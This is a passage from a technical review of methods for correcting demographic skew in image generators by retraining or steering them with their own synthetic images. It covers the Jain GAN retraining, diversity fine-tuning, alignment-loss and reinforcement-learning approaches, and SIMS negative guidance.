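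Even if the FIDs of 12 to 60 between groups are right, the change in proportions probably doesn't account for the whole rise in FID on FFHQ. If two groups differ only in their average features, and a generator shifts half of its output from one group to the other, the overall average moves half the distance between them. FID squares that distance, so the shift adds about a quarter of the FID between the groups, or 3 to 15 points here. The retrained model's FID rose by 22.6. The 3-to-15-point estimate is crude, since there are six groups and they may differ in more than their averages. But the inflated values for small groups would make the estimate too high.

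Lost variety would also raise FID. When *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) compared versions of StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, those with high recall had lower FID than those with high precision. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues distrust FID for comparing different kinds of model, but they consider large values a fairly reliable sign that training has gone wrong.

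Researchers could separate the two explanations by drawing faces at random from the original generator, keeping equal numbers from each group, and computing the FID and recall of those faces against FFHQ. Any change from the original scores would come from the new proportions, and the rest of the retrained GAN's change would come from the search and the retraining. Jain and colleagues don't report this comparison.

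### The fall in recall

Recall on FFHQ has the same problem as FID, because most of the reference photographs show white people and the retrained model draws far fewer of them. However, this change in proportions is unlikely to explain the whole fall in recall. If the original generator covered 43% of every group, and retraining removed all its white faces but left the others untouched, recall would still be about 0.13, because the annotators hired by Maluleke and colleagues perceived 31% of FFHQ faces as something other than white. The measured value was 0.101, even though the retrained model still draws white faces about a sixth of the time. The calculation isn't conclusive, because 0.13 is too high if the original model covered the smaller groups much less well than white faces.

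CIFAR-10 provides a cleaner test, because Jain and colleagues could compare every model with the original, balanced photographs.

| Training | Fairness discrepancy | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 balanced photographs | 0.0286 | 4.36 | 0.633 | 0.568 |
| 20,431 long-tailed photographs | 0.2279 | 11.13 | 0.694 | 0.440 |
| The same photographs, with penalty | 0.2183 | 10.30 | 0.684 | 0.463 |
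| Old model fine-tuned on balanced synthetic images, with penalty | 0.0290 | 6.44 | 0.697 | 0.386 |
| The same, with part of the discriminator frozen | 0.0285 | 6.56 | 0.698 | 0.395 |
| New model on balanced synthetic images | 0.0288 | 6.38 | 0.677 | 0.391 |
| New model on balanced synthetic images, with penalty | 0.0281 | 6.32 | 0.680 | 0.388 |

Retraining corrected the class shares as well as training on balanced photographs did. The skewed model had mostly inherited its bias from its training photographs, which themselves have a discrepancy of 0.22. That figure assumes that class sizes in the long-tailed set shrink by a constant factor, which reproduces the set's total of 20,431 almost exactly. Retraining also closed about 70% of the gap in FID, but by Jain and colleagues' own argument, much of that improvement reflects better class proportions and is weak evidence of better image quality.

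Recall still fell, from 0.440 to 0.388, even though a model that draws more of the rare classes should cover more of a balanced reference set. The way recall is computed may exaggerate the fall. It uses balls around the generated images, which are bigger where those images are sparse, and this may have inflated the skewed model's score on its rare classes. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) also notes that such measures are hard to estimate when images have many features.

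Both problems are less serious in a comparison between the retrained model and the GAN trained on balanced photographs, because the two have nearly identical class shares. The retrained model covers 39% of the reference images, and the other GAN covers 57%. Jain and colleagues write that their approach learns the balanced distribution almost as well as training on the full dataset, which is true of the class shares but not of the variety of the images.

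Some of the gap must come from the number of photographs, because the first GAN was trained on fewer than half as many. The smaller training set is unlikely to be the only reason, since the reweighting baseline reached a recall of 0.510 with the same 20,431 photographs, although its classes remained skewed.

### Where the variety went

Retraining without rebalancing offers some indirect evidence. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained StyleGAN2 on FFHQ, then trained each new model on 70,000 faces generated by the previous one. When they sampled the faces at random, precision and recall both fell. When they used truncation, which favours typical images, precision rose but recall fell faster than with random sampling.

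Jain and colleagues' faces followed the truncated pattern, with higher precision and much lower recall. On CIFAR-10, precision fell from 0.694 to 0.680 in the recommended version, which is closer to what happened with random sampling. This suggests that the faces lost variety both because the model was trained on generated images and because the training set was narrower than the generator's full range. The search may have narrowed the set by collecting neighbours of a limited number of starting points, and making 45 edited copies of each face may have contributed. Separating these effects would require retraining the model on a random, unbalanced sample of its own output and on a balanced sample collected by rejection sampling, and the published experiments include neither.

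The loss of recall is compatible with the finding that very few of the synthetic faces match each other in a face-recognition test, because that test compares only identity. Fifty thousand different people can share a small range of backgrounds, clothes and camera angles. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that FID on FFHQ is most sensitive to regions outside the face, where Inception detects things like bow ties and graduation caps. They add that precision and recall usually rely on ImageNet classifiers as well. Some of the lost variety may therefore be in the surroundings rather than the people, which would matter less for fairness. Without recall figures for each racial group, readers cannot tell whether the groups that retraining was meant to help became more uniform.

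Generating more faces didn't reliably help either. Jain and colleagues pretrained face-recognition systems on sets with 15,000 or 50,000 synthetic people per group, then trained them further on real photographs. They tested three systems, with faces from both latent spaces and three collections of real photographs. For two of those collections, VGGFace2 and BUPT-BalancedFace, there are 12 comparisons between the smaller and larger synthetic sets. The larger set gave higher accuracy on African faces in six and lower accuracy in the other six. The larger sets also had more images per person, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of adding people, but the results fit the idea that a generator can keep producing new images long after they stop adding new information.

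### Fine-tuning or starting again

The retrained versions differ much less from each other than from the original. Fine-tuning continues training the old model on the balanced images, with a learning rate ten times lower to preserve more of its earlier training. On faces, its typical error per group was 4.2 percentage points, against 3.9 for the recommended version, but its recall was two-thirds higher (0.168 against 0.101). That looks like the better trade-off, though both recall figures are poor. Jain and colleagues also tried freezing the last five layers of the discriminator to preserve image quality, but this made no clear difference.

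Jain and colleagues prefer training from scratch because fine-tuning requires the old discriminator, which developers often don't release and which was trained directly on the private photographs.

The case for including the penalty is weak. When a new model was trained on balanced faces, the discrepancy was 0.0947 with the penalty and 0.0992 without it, a difference within the margin of error, while recall was lower with the penalty, at 0.101 compared with 0.148. If the code matches the printed algorithm, the penalty can't have caused either difference, and the lower recall would reflect variation between training runs. In that case, the apparent advantage of fine-tuning may also be partly due to chance.

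### Research since 2023

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the retraining experiment. Projects that need balanced faces from StyleGAN2 tend to select them without changing the generator. *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (Tan, Shen and Zhou, 2020) had already shown how to get more balanced output from an unchanged GAN by shifting the distribution of latent vectors. *Sampling Strategies for Mitigating Bias in Face Synthesis Methods* (2024) also oversamples the parts of the latent space that produce under-represented groups.

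Random sampling is enough when a project needs only a few thousand faces. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026) generated more than 450,000 StyleGAN2 faces, labelled their age, gender and ethnicity with the FairFace classifier, and kept a balanced set of 4,000, less than 1% of them. *SynthFaces* (2026) used FairFace to check existing face datasets, found all of them heavily skewed, and instead introduced a new three-stage process for generating a balanced one.

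*Taming the Tail in Class Conditional GANs* (2024) addresses the poor image quality of rare classes in long-tailed data during the original training. It trains a GAN partly without class labels, so that what the model learns from common classes can also be used for rare ones. This approach requires the real photographs that Jain and colleagues set out to do without. They left open whether their method would work for diffusion models.

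## Does it work for text-to-image models?

Jain and colleagues had to search for faces of each group, but a developer with a text-to-image model can simply name the group in the prompt. The harder part is the retraining. Most of these models will draw a Black woman working as a doctor if a user asks for one. Retraining is meant to change what they draw when the user asks only for "a doctor", and that depends on the captions attached to the training images. (Other methods, such as the one in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026), steer each image as the model generates it and leave the weights alone.)

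### Leaving the group out of the caption

A text-to-image model learns a distribution of images for each caption. Let p(x|c, d) be the probability of image x when the prompt names both a subject c, such as a doctor, and a group d. Suppose a developer generates images from such prompts in the target shares t(d), then trains the model on them with captions that mention only c. The training images for the neutral caption follow

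q(x|c) = Σ t(d) p(x|c, d)

which is the earlier rebalancing formula applied to a single prompt. A model that learned this distribution perfectly would draw doctors in the target proportions.

If the captions still name the demographic group, an image of a Black woman doctor trains the model on the caption "a Black woman doctor" rather than "a doctor". This changes the output for the neutral prompt only indirectly, because all prompts share the same weights. The model also has little to learn from its own images, since they are roughly what it already generates for those captions.

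### Diversity fine-tuning

Esposito and colleagues at Runway, an image and video company, tried both kinds of caption in a method they call diversity fine-tuning. Their prompt template combined a camera shot, age group, ethnicity, gender, profession, clothing and location, drawing on 57 ethnicities and 170 professions. They used the language model GPT-3.5 to expand the filled-in templates into more detailed prompts with varied settings. They then used Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) to generate about 89,000 images, split almost equally between men and women. Only 596 prompts were for non-binary people.

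The researchers fine-tuned SDXL itself and the older, smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these images. They tested each model on 340 prompts that named no gender or ethnicity, with 10 random seeds per prompt. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, labelled the perceived gender and skin tone of the people in the images, though it got skin tone right only 63.4% of the time. Esposito and colleagues also tested a smaller training set of 35,600 images with equal numbers of light, medium and dark skin tones, but did not report gender ratios for that set.

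| Model and training images | Group named in caption | Women-to-men ratio | Light, medium and dark shares | Dark-to-light ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | – | 0.45 | 0.81, 0.02, 0.18 | 0.22 |
| With 89,000 images | yes | 0.89 | 0.57, 0.12, 0.32 | 0.55 |
| With 89,000 images | no | 1.57 | 0.61, 0.21, 0.18 | 0.29 |
| With 35,600 balanced images | no | – | 0.39, 0.26, 0.34 | 0.85 |
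| SDXL, original | – | 0.46 | 0.91, 0.01, 0.08 | 0.08 |
| With 89,000 images | yes | 0.45 | 0.85, 0.02, 0.14 | 0.16 |
| With 89,000 images | no | 0.61 | 0.74, 0.14, 0.12 | 0.16 |
| With 35,600 balanced images | yes | – | 0.79, 0.06, 0.15 | 0.19 |
| With 35,600 balanced images | no | – | 0.48, 0.11, 0.41 | 0.86 |

Only the SDXL rows are for a model trained on its own images. When the captions named the group, SDXL's gender ratio didn't improve, which fits the argument that a model learns little from such captions on its own images. Stable Diffusion 1.5's gender ratio nearly doubled with the same captions, perhaps because SDXL's images differ from its own and so gave it more to learn. Esposito and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two models, so this explanation is only a conjecture that fits their results.

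The paper's headline figures are relative improvements, which make some of the changes sound larger than they are. The 150% improvement for skin tone in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a rise from 0.22 to 0.55, and the 100% improvement for SDXL is a rise from 0.08 to 0.16. Both results still fail the 80% rule.

The balanced set worked much better than the larger set, with less than half as many images. The larger set used ethnicity as a rough proxy for skin tone, and its images were evidently still unbalanced even though the prompts were balanced. For the smaller set, the researchers sorted the images by BLIP-2's labels and combined about 11,900 of each tone. Retraining on this set lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's fairness discrepancy across the three tones from 0.59 to 0.09 (the worst possible value is 0.82) and SDXL's from 0.71 to 0.28.

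Training on one skin tone at a time confirmed that the output follows the composition of the training set. Dark-skinned people made up 18% of the people Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew before this training, 81% after it trained on 11,900 images of dark-skinned people, and 6% after it trained on the same number of images of light-skinned people. Medium tones responded less, reaching only 32% after training on them alone, perhaps because BLIP-2 has trouble recognising them.

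The last row of the table is the best evidence here that a text-to-image model can correct its own skew using its own images. But BLIP-2 both selected the training images and counted the results, and people with medium skin, whom the dark-to-light ratio of 0.86 doesn't include, still made up only 11% of the output.

### Overshoot and the choice of teacher

Half of the people in the 89,000 training images were women. When the captions left out gender, the share of women rose after retraining from 31% to 61% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 32% to 38% in SDXL. Neither model matched the proportion in its training set, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 overshooting it and SDXL falling short.

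At 61% women, the ratio of men to women is 0.64, so by the 80% rule the model is now biased against men. The test that Esposito and colleagues set out misses this because it checks only whether the ratio of women to men is at least 0.8, so a model that drew only women would pass. The researchers still reasonably judge the version with 47% women to be more balanced.

They don't explain the overshoot. Guidance could contribute if fine-tuning changes the model's prompted and unprompted output by different amounts. A developer can't assume the final group shares will match those in the training set, and may have to adjust the set's composition after measuring the tuned model's output.

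The evidence on image quality comes from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was tuned on images from a stronger model, SDXL. In side-by-side comparisons with the original, people preferred the tuned model's faces 64.1% of the time and found its pictures more photorealistic 55.1% of the time. A score for how well images match their captions barely changed, from 0.2573 to 0.2543. Because SDXL produces better pictures than Stable Diffusion 1.5, we would expect some improvement from training on its output. SDXL can't gain that advantage from its own output, and Esposito and colleagues report no equivalent comparison for it.

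They found problems in some images after tuning, including a waxy finish and "concept bleeding", in which a detail meant for one part of a picture spreads to another. They traced the bleeding to SDXL, which has the same fault. They didn't measure recall or within-group diversity, so their results can't show whether diversity fine-tuning causes the kind of loss seen in Jain and colleagues' GAN.

### Correcting the shares during training

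*Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that generates a fresh batch of images with the current model at every training step, instead of using a fixed training set. It compares each batch with the target distribution and adjusts the model to reduce the gap, so training can respond if the shares start to overshoot.

Each step works as follows:

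1. Generate a batch of images from a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of the face of a doctor, a person".
2. Find the face in each image and use an auxiliary classifier to estimate the probability that it belongs to each group.
3. Draw one random label per image from the target distribution, and match labels to images so that the total change in probabilities is as small as possible.
4. Average this matching over many random draws, which gives the probability that each image should have each label.
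5. Where one label's probability exceeds a threshold, usually 0.8, adjust the model to make the classifier more confident of that label.

For example, a batch of 24 images might show 20 men and 4 women when the target is equal shares. The matching ranks the images by the classifier's estimated probability that they show a woman. With a threshold of 0.8, the top ten receive the label "woman", the bottom ten receive "man", and the middle four receive no label. The model learns to turn the six men nearest the classifier's dividing line into women. If the target is 75% and 25%, only the random labels in step 3 change.

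Shen and colleagues call the penalty for missing these labels the distributional alignment loss. Unlike the penalty printed in Jain and colleagues' paper, it uses the classifier's probabilities, so it provides a gradient. A second penalty penalizes differences between each image and the one the original model generates from the same starting noise. It is weaker where the image has to change, especially on the face. A third keeps generated faces close to real ones from the CelebA and FairFace datasets. The method needs real photographs both for this comparison and for training its classifiers, which would be a drawback for a developer who has only the generator.

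### Why the exact gradient fails

To train the model this way, the gradient has to pass back from the finished image through every denoising step. A change in the weights affects each step directly, and also indirectly by changing the input to all later steps. In simplified form, the gradient of the finished image is

−Σ A(t) B(t) g(t)

where g(t) is the gradient of the network's noise prediction at step t, A(t) is a fixed weight, and B(t) collects the indirect effects. B(t) is a product with one factor for every step still to come, so it can grow exponentially with their number. The earliest, noisiest steps then dominate the sum, and their contributions vary wildly. When Shen and colleagues tried the exact gradient on a simple test task, the loss had not fallen after 1,000 iterations.

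They solve this by setting both A(t) and B(t) to 1, which leaves −Σ g(t). This treats the input to each step as fixed and gives every step equal weight. An earlier version of the paper by Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) called the result a "biased" gradient, in the statistical sense that it differs systematically from the true one. This gradient reduced the loss in the test where the exact gradient had failed.

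### What the alignment loss achieved

Shen and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. They changed only the text encoder, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. Their bias score is the average difference in share between pairs of groups, so 0 means equal shares. They used two genders and four broad racial categories, which give eight combinations. They trained separate classifiers for the final measurement.

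| Correction | Gender bias | Racial bias | Bias over eight combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gender only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Race only | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

A gender score of 0.67 means the more common gender made up about 84% of the images for an average occupation. Correcting gender alone reduced this to about 62%. Some of the remaining gap is sampling error, since even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.10 with the 60 images per occupation in that test. The images matched their prompts about as well as before.

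Correcting bias in one attribute did not correct it in another, and could make it worse. The share of people classified as old fell from 20.2% to 14.7% after the model was tuned for race and gender together. Shen and colleagues then added a target of 75% young and 25% old, and the model drew 24.8% old people on average without losing balance on gender or race. They applied the age target within each combination of gender and race. Otherwise, the model could have met all three targets by drawing young white women and old Black men.

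The correction carried over only partly to prompts unlike those in training. On 40 occupation-related captions from a public image collection, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting", gender bias fell from 0.60 to 0.32 and racial bias from 0.39 to 0.30. A prompt for a painting of a woman produced more Asian women than before, but no more Black or Indian women. Adding sports, personal descriptions and more varied captions to the training prompts reduced bias on all of these kinds of prompts, but more images blended male and female features.

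The model may learn to produce images that the classifier mislabels. Shen and colleagues found that tuning the U-Net, the network that removes the noise, could damage skin texture and produce faces that the classifier assigned to one gender and people saw as the other. Selecting finished images, as Jain and colleagues did, can let through a classifier's existing mistakes but doesn't teach the generator to cause new ones. In Shen and colleagues' tests, tuning the text encoder was safer and worked about as well, with a gender bias of 0.23 compared with 0.22 for the U-Net. Learning only five extra vectors to place before the prompt reduced the bias to 0.24. Even with the text encoder, some faces and cartoons looked less natural.

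Each of the main runs took about 48 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, and the gender run generated 240,000 training images. *LightFair* (2025) reports better results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a quarter of the training burden. It generates images from prompts that name each group and finds the average position of each group's images in CLIP's feature space. Then it tunes the text encoder until the neutral prompt for an occupation is equally far from each average. To protect image quality, it uses the tuned encoder only in the later denoising steps. The method depends on equal distances producing equal shares of each group in the output, which the paper proves under certain assumptions. In its tests on 80 occupations, gender bias tended to be stronger when the distances differed more.

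Some bias can survive tuning and show up only under certain prompts. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) searched for prompts that still made a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, already debiased with LoRA, draw mostly men. Another 2,000 training steps with such prompts reduced the share of men further and made the model more resistant to new prompts of this kind.

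### Rewarding rare groups

Work on newer models has turned to reinforcement learning. The model generates a group of images for one prompt, each image receives a reward, and training makes the images with higher rewards more likely and the others less likely. The images come from the model itself, as in retraining on a balanced set, but the model trains on all of them with different weights and generates new ones as it changes. The reward can be based on a simple count of a classifier's labels, because no gradient has to pass through the classifier.

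Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, use such a count in a method called Fair-GRPO. If N(k) of the N images for a prompt belong to group k, each of those images receives a reward of roughly

log[(N − N(k)) / N(k)]

In a batch of eight images of men and two of women, each image of a woman gets a reward of about +1.39 and each image of a man gets about −1.39. For attributes with more than two categories, the method subtracts the average reward, so a balanced batch gets a reward of zero. A penalty also keeps the model close to the original.

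The main score, from 0 to 1, measures how evenly a model spreads gender, age and race, combining results from neutral prompts and loaded ones such as "a professional person" or "a poor person". Fair-GRPO raised it from 0.52 to 0.68 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 0.66 to 0.79 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with little change in image quality. The same family of classifiers supplied both the rewards and the final score, so some of the gain may be specific to those classifiers.

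Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in the ordinary way on a face dataset. The score reached only 0.62, and the images' aesthetic rating fell from 5.79 to 5.34, while Fair-GRPO's rating was 5.76. This doesn't fairly test retraining on a model's own balanced images, because the dataset mixed photographs from existing collections with about 20,000 pictures from eight different generators.

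Their benchmark shows a weakness in testing only with neutral prompts, as Esposito and colleagues did. Of eight models, SDXL was the most even on neutral prompts, scoring 0.82, but it scored only 0.29 on the loaded prompts that affected it most. A model could therefore look corrected for "a person" and still draw a narrow range of people for "a professional person".

In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) argue that counting labels discards information. If no image in a batch is labeled Indian, a reward based on counts doesn't indicate which image came closest. Their method, MultiMaxPO, scores every image for every group and rewards a set of k images for the best score in each group. The first good example of a missing group therefore adds much more to the reward than a second example of a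 group already represented.

When each image clearly belongs to one group, a group with share q appears at least once among k images with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. A small increase in q raises this probability by about k(1 − q)^(k − 1) times that increase. With k = 5, this factor is 4.8 for a group at 1% and 0.13 for a group at 60%, so the same small increase raises the probability 37 times as much for the rarer group. The sum of these probabilities across groups is highest when all shares are equal.

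The researchers tuned two models on 1,080 prompts about people and tested them on 200 occupations, with 16 images each. The scores below come from FairFace, a classifier not used in training. A score of 1 means all groups appear equally often, and 0 means everyone belongs to the same group.

| Training | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, five racial categories | The same model, ten combinations of race and gender | FLUX.1-dev, five racial categories |
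|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.494 | 0.530 | 0.387 |
| Reward based on counts | 0.561 | 0.592 | 0.474 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.771 | 0.746 | 0.581 |

About 40% of the original images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium would have had to show a different group to make the shares equal across the five categories. After MultiMaxPO, 18% would have. The gain was also large when measured with a second evaluator that, like the first, was not used in training, and automatic scores for image quality stayed level or rose slightly. The results for FLUX.1-dev varied more between training runs. Tuning it on general prompts about people did not improve gender balance for occupations, because the two sets of prompts leaned towards opposite genders.

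These scores pool the images from all 200 occupations, which can hide skews that cancel out. In 16-image batches for a single occupation, the tuned Stable Diffusion model produced all five racial categories only 19% of the time, up from 9% before tuning. If it drew the five categories equally often for each occupation, the figure would be 86%. Onoda and colleagues add that their method can only rebalance groups the model already draws.

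### What developers disclose

No developer seems to have said publicly that it trained a deployed image model on a balanced set of the model's own images. The closest statement is in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, published with the image generator that the company built into ChatGPT in March 2025. OpenAI said it planned to reduce bias partly by "incorporating more diverse examples into the post-training mixture", but didn't specify whether those examples would be photographs or generated images.

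That generator was already less skewed than its predecessor, DALL·E 3. When a prompt asked for one person without stating demographics, the share of white people fell from 90% to 67%, the share of Black people rose from 0% to 19%, and the share of men fell from 86% to 79%. OpenAI didn't say what caused the improvement. The two systems also work differently, since DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model and the newer generator is autoregressive, meaning it produces an image piece by piece.

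OpenAI also tested for the opposite error, in which a model adds variety where the prompt implies a particular group, as with "the founding fathers". The new generator matched the expected demographics 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. Retraining with neutral captions could cause this error if the correction spread to such prompts. The main tests by Esposito and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues don't measure whether it does.

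Later disclosures are less informative. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) says the training data came from public sources, partners, and users, trainers and researchers. It reports no demographic results and doesn't mention rebalanced synthetic images. Runway published the work by Esposito and colleagues on diversity fine-tuning on its website in October 2023. The announcement presents the method as research and doesn't mention its use in any Runway product.

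## Can a model's own images serve as examples of what to avoid?

*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues, 2024) uses a model's own images as examples of what to avoid, whereas the methods so far train a model to imitate a chosen set of them. Its method, SIMS, trains a copy of a diffusion model on the model's own images, then steers the original away from what the copy would generate, which is a form of negative guidance. SIMS mainly improves image quality, but it can also change the proportion of each group in the generated images.

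### Steering away from a copy

Researchers call the direction that a diffusion model follows at each step the score. Formally, it is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density, so it gives the small change that would raise the image's probability fastest. SIMS combines two scores:

1. Train a base model on real photographs, or take an existing one.
2. Generate about as many images with it as there are photographs.
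3. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on the generated images alone.
4. Generate the final images by following (1 + ω) × base score − ω × copy score.

The last expression equals the base model's score plus ω times the difference between that score and the copy's score. Ordinary guidance has the same form but uses the prediction for an empty prompt in place of the copy's score.

The base model has errors because its training data are limited and its sampler is inexact. A copy trained on the base model's images learns those errors and adds similar ones. The step from base to copy therefore points roughly away from the real distribution, and a step in the opposite direction should cancel some of the original error.

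For example, suppose the real data follow a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1, and the base model has learned a narrower curve with variance 0.8. If the copy repeats the mistake in the same proportion, its variance is 0.64. The score of such a curve is −x divided by the variance, which gives −1.25x for the base and −1.5625x for the copy. At ω = 0.8 the combination is −2.25x + 1.25x = −x, the score of the real data. A larger ω makes the curve too wide.

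This works only if the copy's new errors resemble the base model's. If there are too few synthetic images, the copy learns chance features of the sample. A copy that is fine-tuned too little barely differs from the base model, which leaves almost nothing to steer away from. Developers have to find a good ω and amount of fine-tuning by trial and error.

Each step also needs both networks, which doubles the computation for sampling. A CIFAR-10 image takes 70 network evaluations instead of 35, and a face image takes 158 instead of 79. Alemohammad and colleagues found two partial remedies on ImageNet at 64 pixels. Fine-tuning only the second half of the copy lets the two networks share the first half, which cuts the computation from 2 times to 1.5 times the original but raises FID from 0.92 to 1.01. Leaving the copy out of the first ten steps raises FID only from 0.93 to 0.96. With a budget of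 40 evaluations per image, SIMS and the base model scored about the same, so SIMS helps only when more computation is available.

### Image quality

SIMS improved FID on all four datasets that Alemohammad and colleagues tried. FFHQ-64 is FFHQ reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Dataset | Base model | SIMS | SIMS with some synthetic images in the base model's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.97 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
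| FFHQ-64 | 2.39 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 1.58 | 0.92 | – |
| ImageNet, 512 pixels | 2.56 | 1.73 | – |

The paper's headline improvements of 32.5% for CIFAR-10 and 56.9% for FFHQ-64 are based on the last column. SIMS alone accounts for nearly all of the gain on FFHQ-64 and most of the gain on CIFAR-10.

The 512-pixel experiment offers the most direct comparison with ordinary retraining. Fine-tuning the base model on 1.5 million of its own images worsened FID from 2.56 to 6.07, but steering the base model away from this fine-tuned copy improved FID to 1.73. Autoguidance, an earlier method that steers away from a smaller and less trained model, did better on this dataset, at 1.34. The copy may therefore help partly because it is a suitably weaker model, not only because it learned from synthetic images.

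Alemohammad and colleagues chose ω and the amount of fine-tuning to minimise FID, the same metric they reported. They didn't measure precision and recall, so the results don't show whether the images looked better or were more varied.

### How much synthetic data it tolerates

SIMS may also protect against model collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues tested this over 100 rounds, using points from a two-dimensional bell curve instead of images. Each round trained a small diffusion model on the same 1,000 real points plus some generated by the previous round's model. The table shows the later models' distance from the real distribution as a multiple of the first model's.

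| Synthetic points per round | Standard training | SIMS at its best ω |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1.71 | 0.996 |
| 250 | 2.46 | 1.013 |
| 500 | 3.99 | 1.078 |
| 1,000 | 6.69 | 1.204 |

SIMS prevented almost all of the damage until synthetic points reached about 25% of the number of real ones. Beyond that, it only slowed the damage.

For real images, the test covered only one further round. Alemohammad and colleagues mixed images from the first model into the photographs, trained a second base model on the mixture, and applied SIMS to that. The second model did at least as well as SIMS without contamination as long as the number of synthetic images stayed below about 60% of the number of real ones for CIFAR-10 (30,000 against 50,000) and about 20% for FFHQ-64 (15,000 against 70,000). Small amounts even seemed to help, which is where the 1.33 and 1.03 come from. Alemohammad and colleagues have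 no explanation for this, though the improvement on faces, from 1.04 to 1.03, is too small to need one.

The claim that SIMS can train on its own output indefinitely without collapse therefore rests on the bell curve. A limit that holds for one round of images may not hold for ten, and the limits for two image datasets differ by a factor of three.

### Shifting the share of women

To change how often each group appears, a developer skews the copy in the opposite direction from the desired change. If the copy draws too many men, steering away from it should produce more women.

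Alemohammad and colleagues tried this on the FFHQ-64 model. The FairFace classifier labelled 50.3% of the model's faces as female, and they aimed to raise that share to 70%. They used the classifier to assemble 140,000 generated faces, 70% male and 30% female, and fine-tuned the copy on them. On its own, the copy produced 32% female faces. As ω increased from zero, the female share of the combined model's output rose, reaching 68.5% at ω = 1.5.

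Image quality also improved for both men and women. Alemohammad and colleagues computed FID separately for each gender, against real faces of the same gender, so the mix of men and women couldn't affect the scores. FID was lowest at ω = 1.5 for men and ω = 1.25 for women. This is better evidence about the images within each group than Jain and colleagues provide for their retrained GAN, but FID still can't show whether the faces became more varied.

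A developer can also change ω after training. If the share comes out wrong, adjusting one number takes much less work than assembling a new dataset and retraining.

### Why the shift fell short

A simple calculation predicts a larger effect. If both models draw the same kinds of men and the same kinds of women, and differ only in how often they draw each, then steering should multiply the odds:

new odds = (base odds)^(1 + ω) / (copy odds)^ω

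The base model's odds of generating a woman are about 1 to 1, and the copy was meant to have odds of 30 to 70. At ω = 1, the new odds are 70 to 30, which is the target. At ω = 1.5, they are about 3.56 to 1, or 78% women. The experiment produced 68.5% women.

Part of the gap arises because the copy drew 32% women instead of the target 30%. Using the measured shares lowers the prediction at ω = 1.5 to 76%.

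Another part comes from the sampler. The odds formula describes finished images, but the sampler combines scores at every noise level, which produces a slightly different distribution. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the target distribution and the generated one for guidance in general. A toy case gives a sense of the size of the difference. Each image is a single number, +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and both networks' scores are exact. Solving the sampler's equation numerically with the measured shares gives 73% women.

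| At ω = 1.5 | Female share |
|---|---|
| Odds formula, intended shares (50% and 30%) | 78% |
| Odds formula, measured shares (50.3% and 32%) | 76% |
| Toy case with step-by-step sampling | 73% |
| Experiment | 68.5% |

That leaves four or five points unexplained. Real networks only approximate their scores, and fine-tuning may have changed which men and women the copy draws as well as how many. Classifier errors also pull any measured share towards one half. The sampler's settings could contribute too, since Roos and colleagues found that changing these settings alone can raise or lower a group's share. Alemohammad and colleagues don't discuss the gap, so its remaining causes are guesswork.

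The measured 68.5% is what the formula gives at ω = 1, so in practice the guidance had about two thirds of its nominal strength. More exact samplers exist. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) explicitly defines the target distribution, then generates many images together and resamples them so that the output approaches it. Reducing the error takes more computation, which SIMS has already doubled.

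### Would it repair a biased model?

Alemohammad and colleagues started with a gender-balanced model and made it unbalanced. This shows that the method can change the gender shares, but starting from an even split is the easy case. They didn't try the harder case of race in the same FFHQ data, where only about 4% of the faces are Black.

Going by the odds formula, raising a group from 4% to 50% at ω = 1 would require a copy that draws the group only 0.17% of the time, or about once in 577 images. This is easier than building a balanced set because the developer needs plenty of majority images, which the model produces readily, and hardly any of the rare ones. Label errors also do less harm. The classifier that spoiled the balanced set in the earlier example would leave only 0.2% minority images among those it labels as majority, close to the required share.

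But if the guidance again had only two thirds of its nominal strength, the group would reach about 26% instead of 50%. A larger ω could compensate, but it might distort the images. The method also relies on the difference between two networks where both are least reliable, because the base model was trained on few faces from the group and the copy was fine-tuned on almost none. Any flaws in how the base model draws the group could grow along with the group's share.

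### Pairing bad examples with good ones

SIMS needs no real photographs once the base model exists. *SCoFT* (Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues, 2024) combines a model's own images with a small set of real ones. Its method, self-contrastive fine-tuning, aims to stop Stable Diffusion from drawing stereotyped pictures of particular countries. People who had lived in China, Korea, India, Mexico or Nigeria for at least five years collected 150 to 200 captioned images for each country to serve as the good examples.

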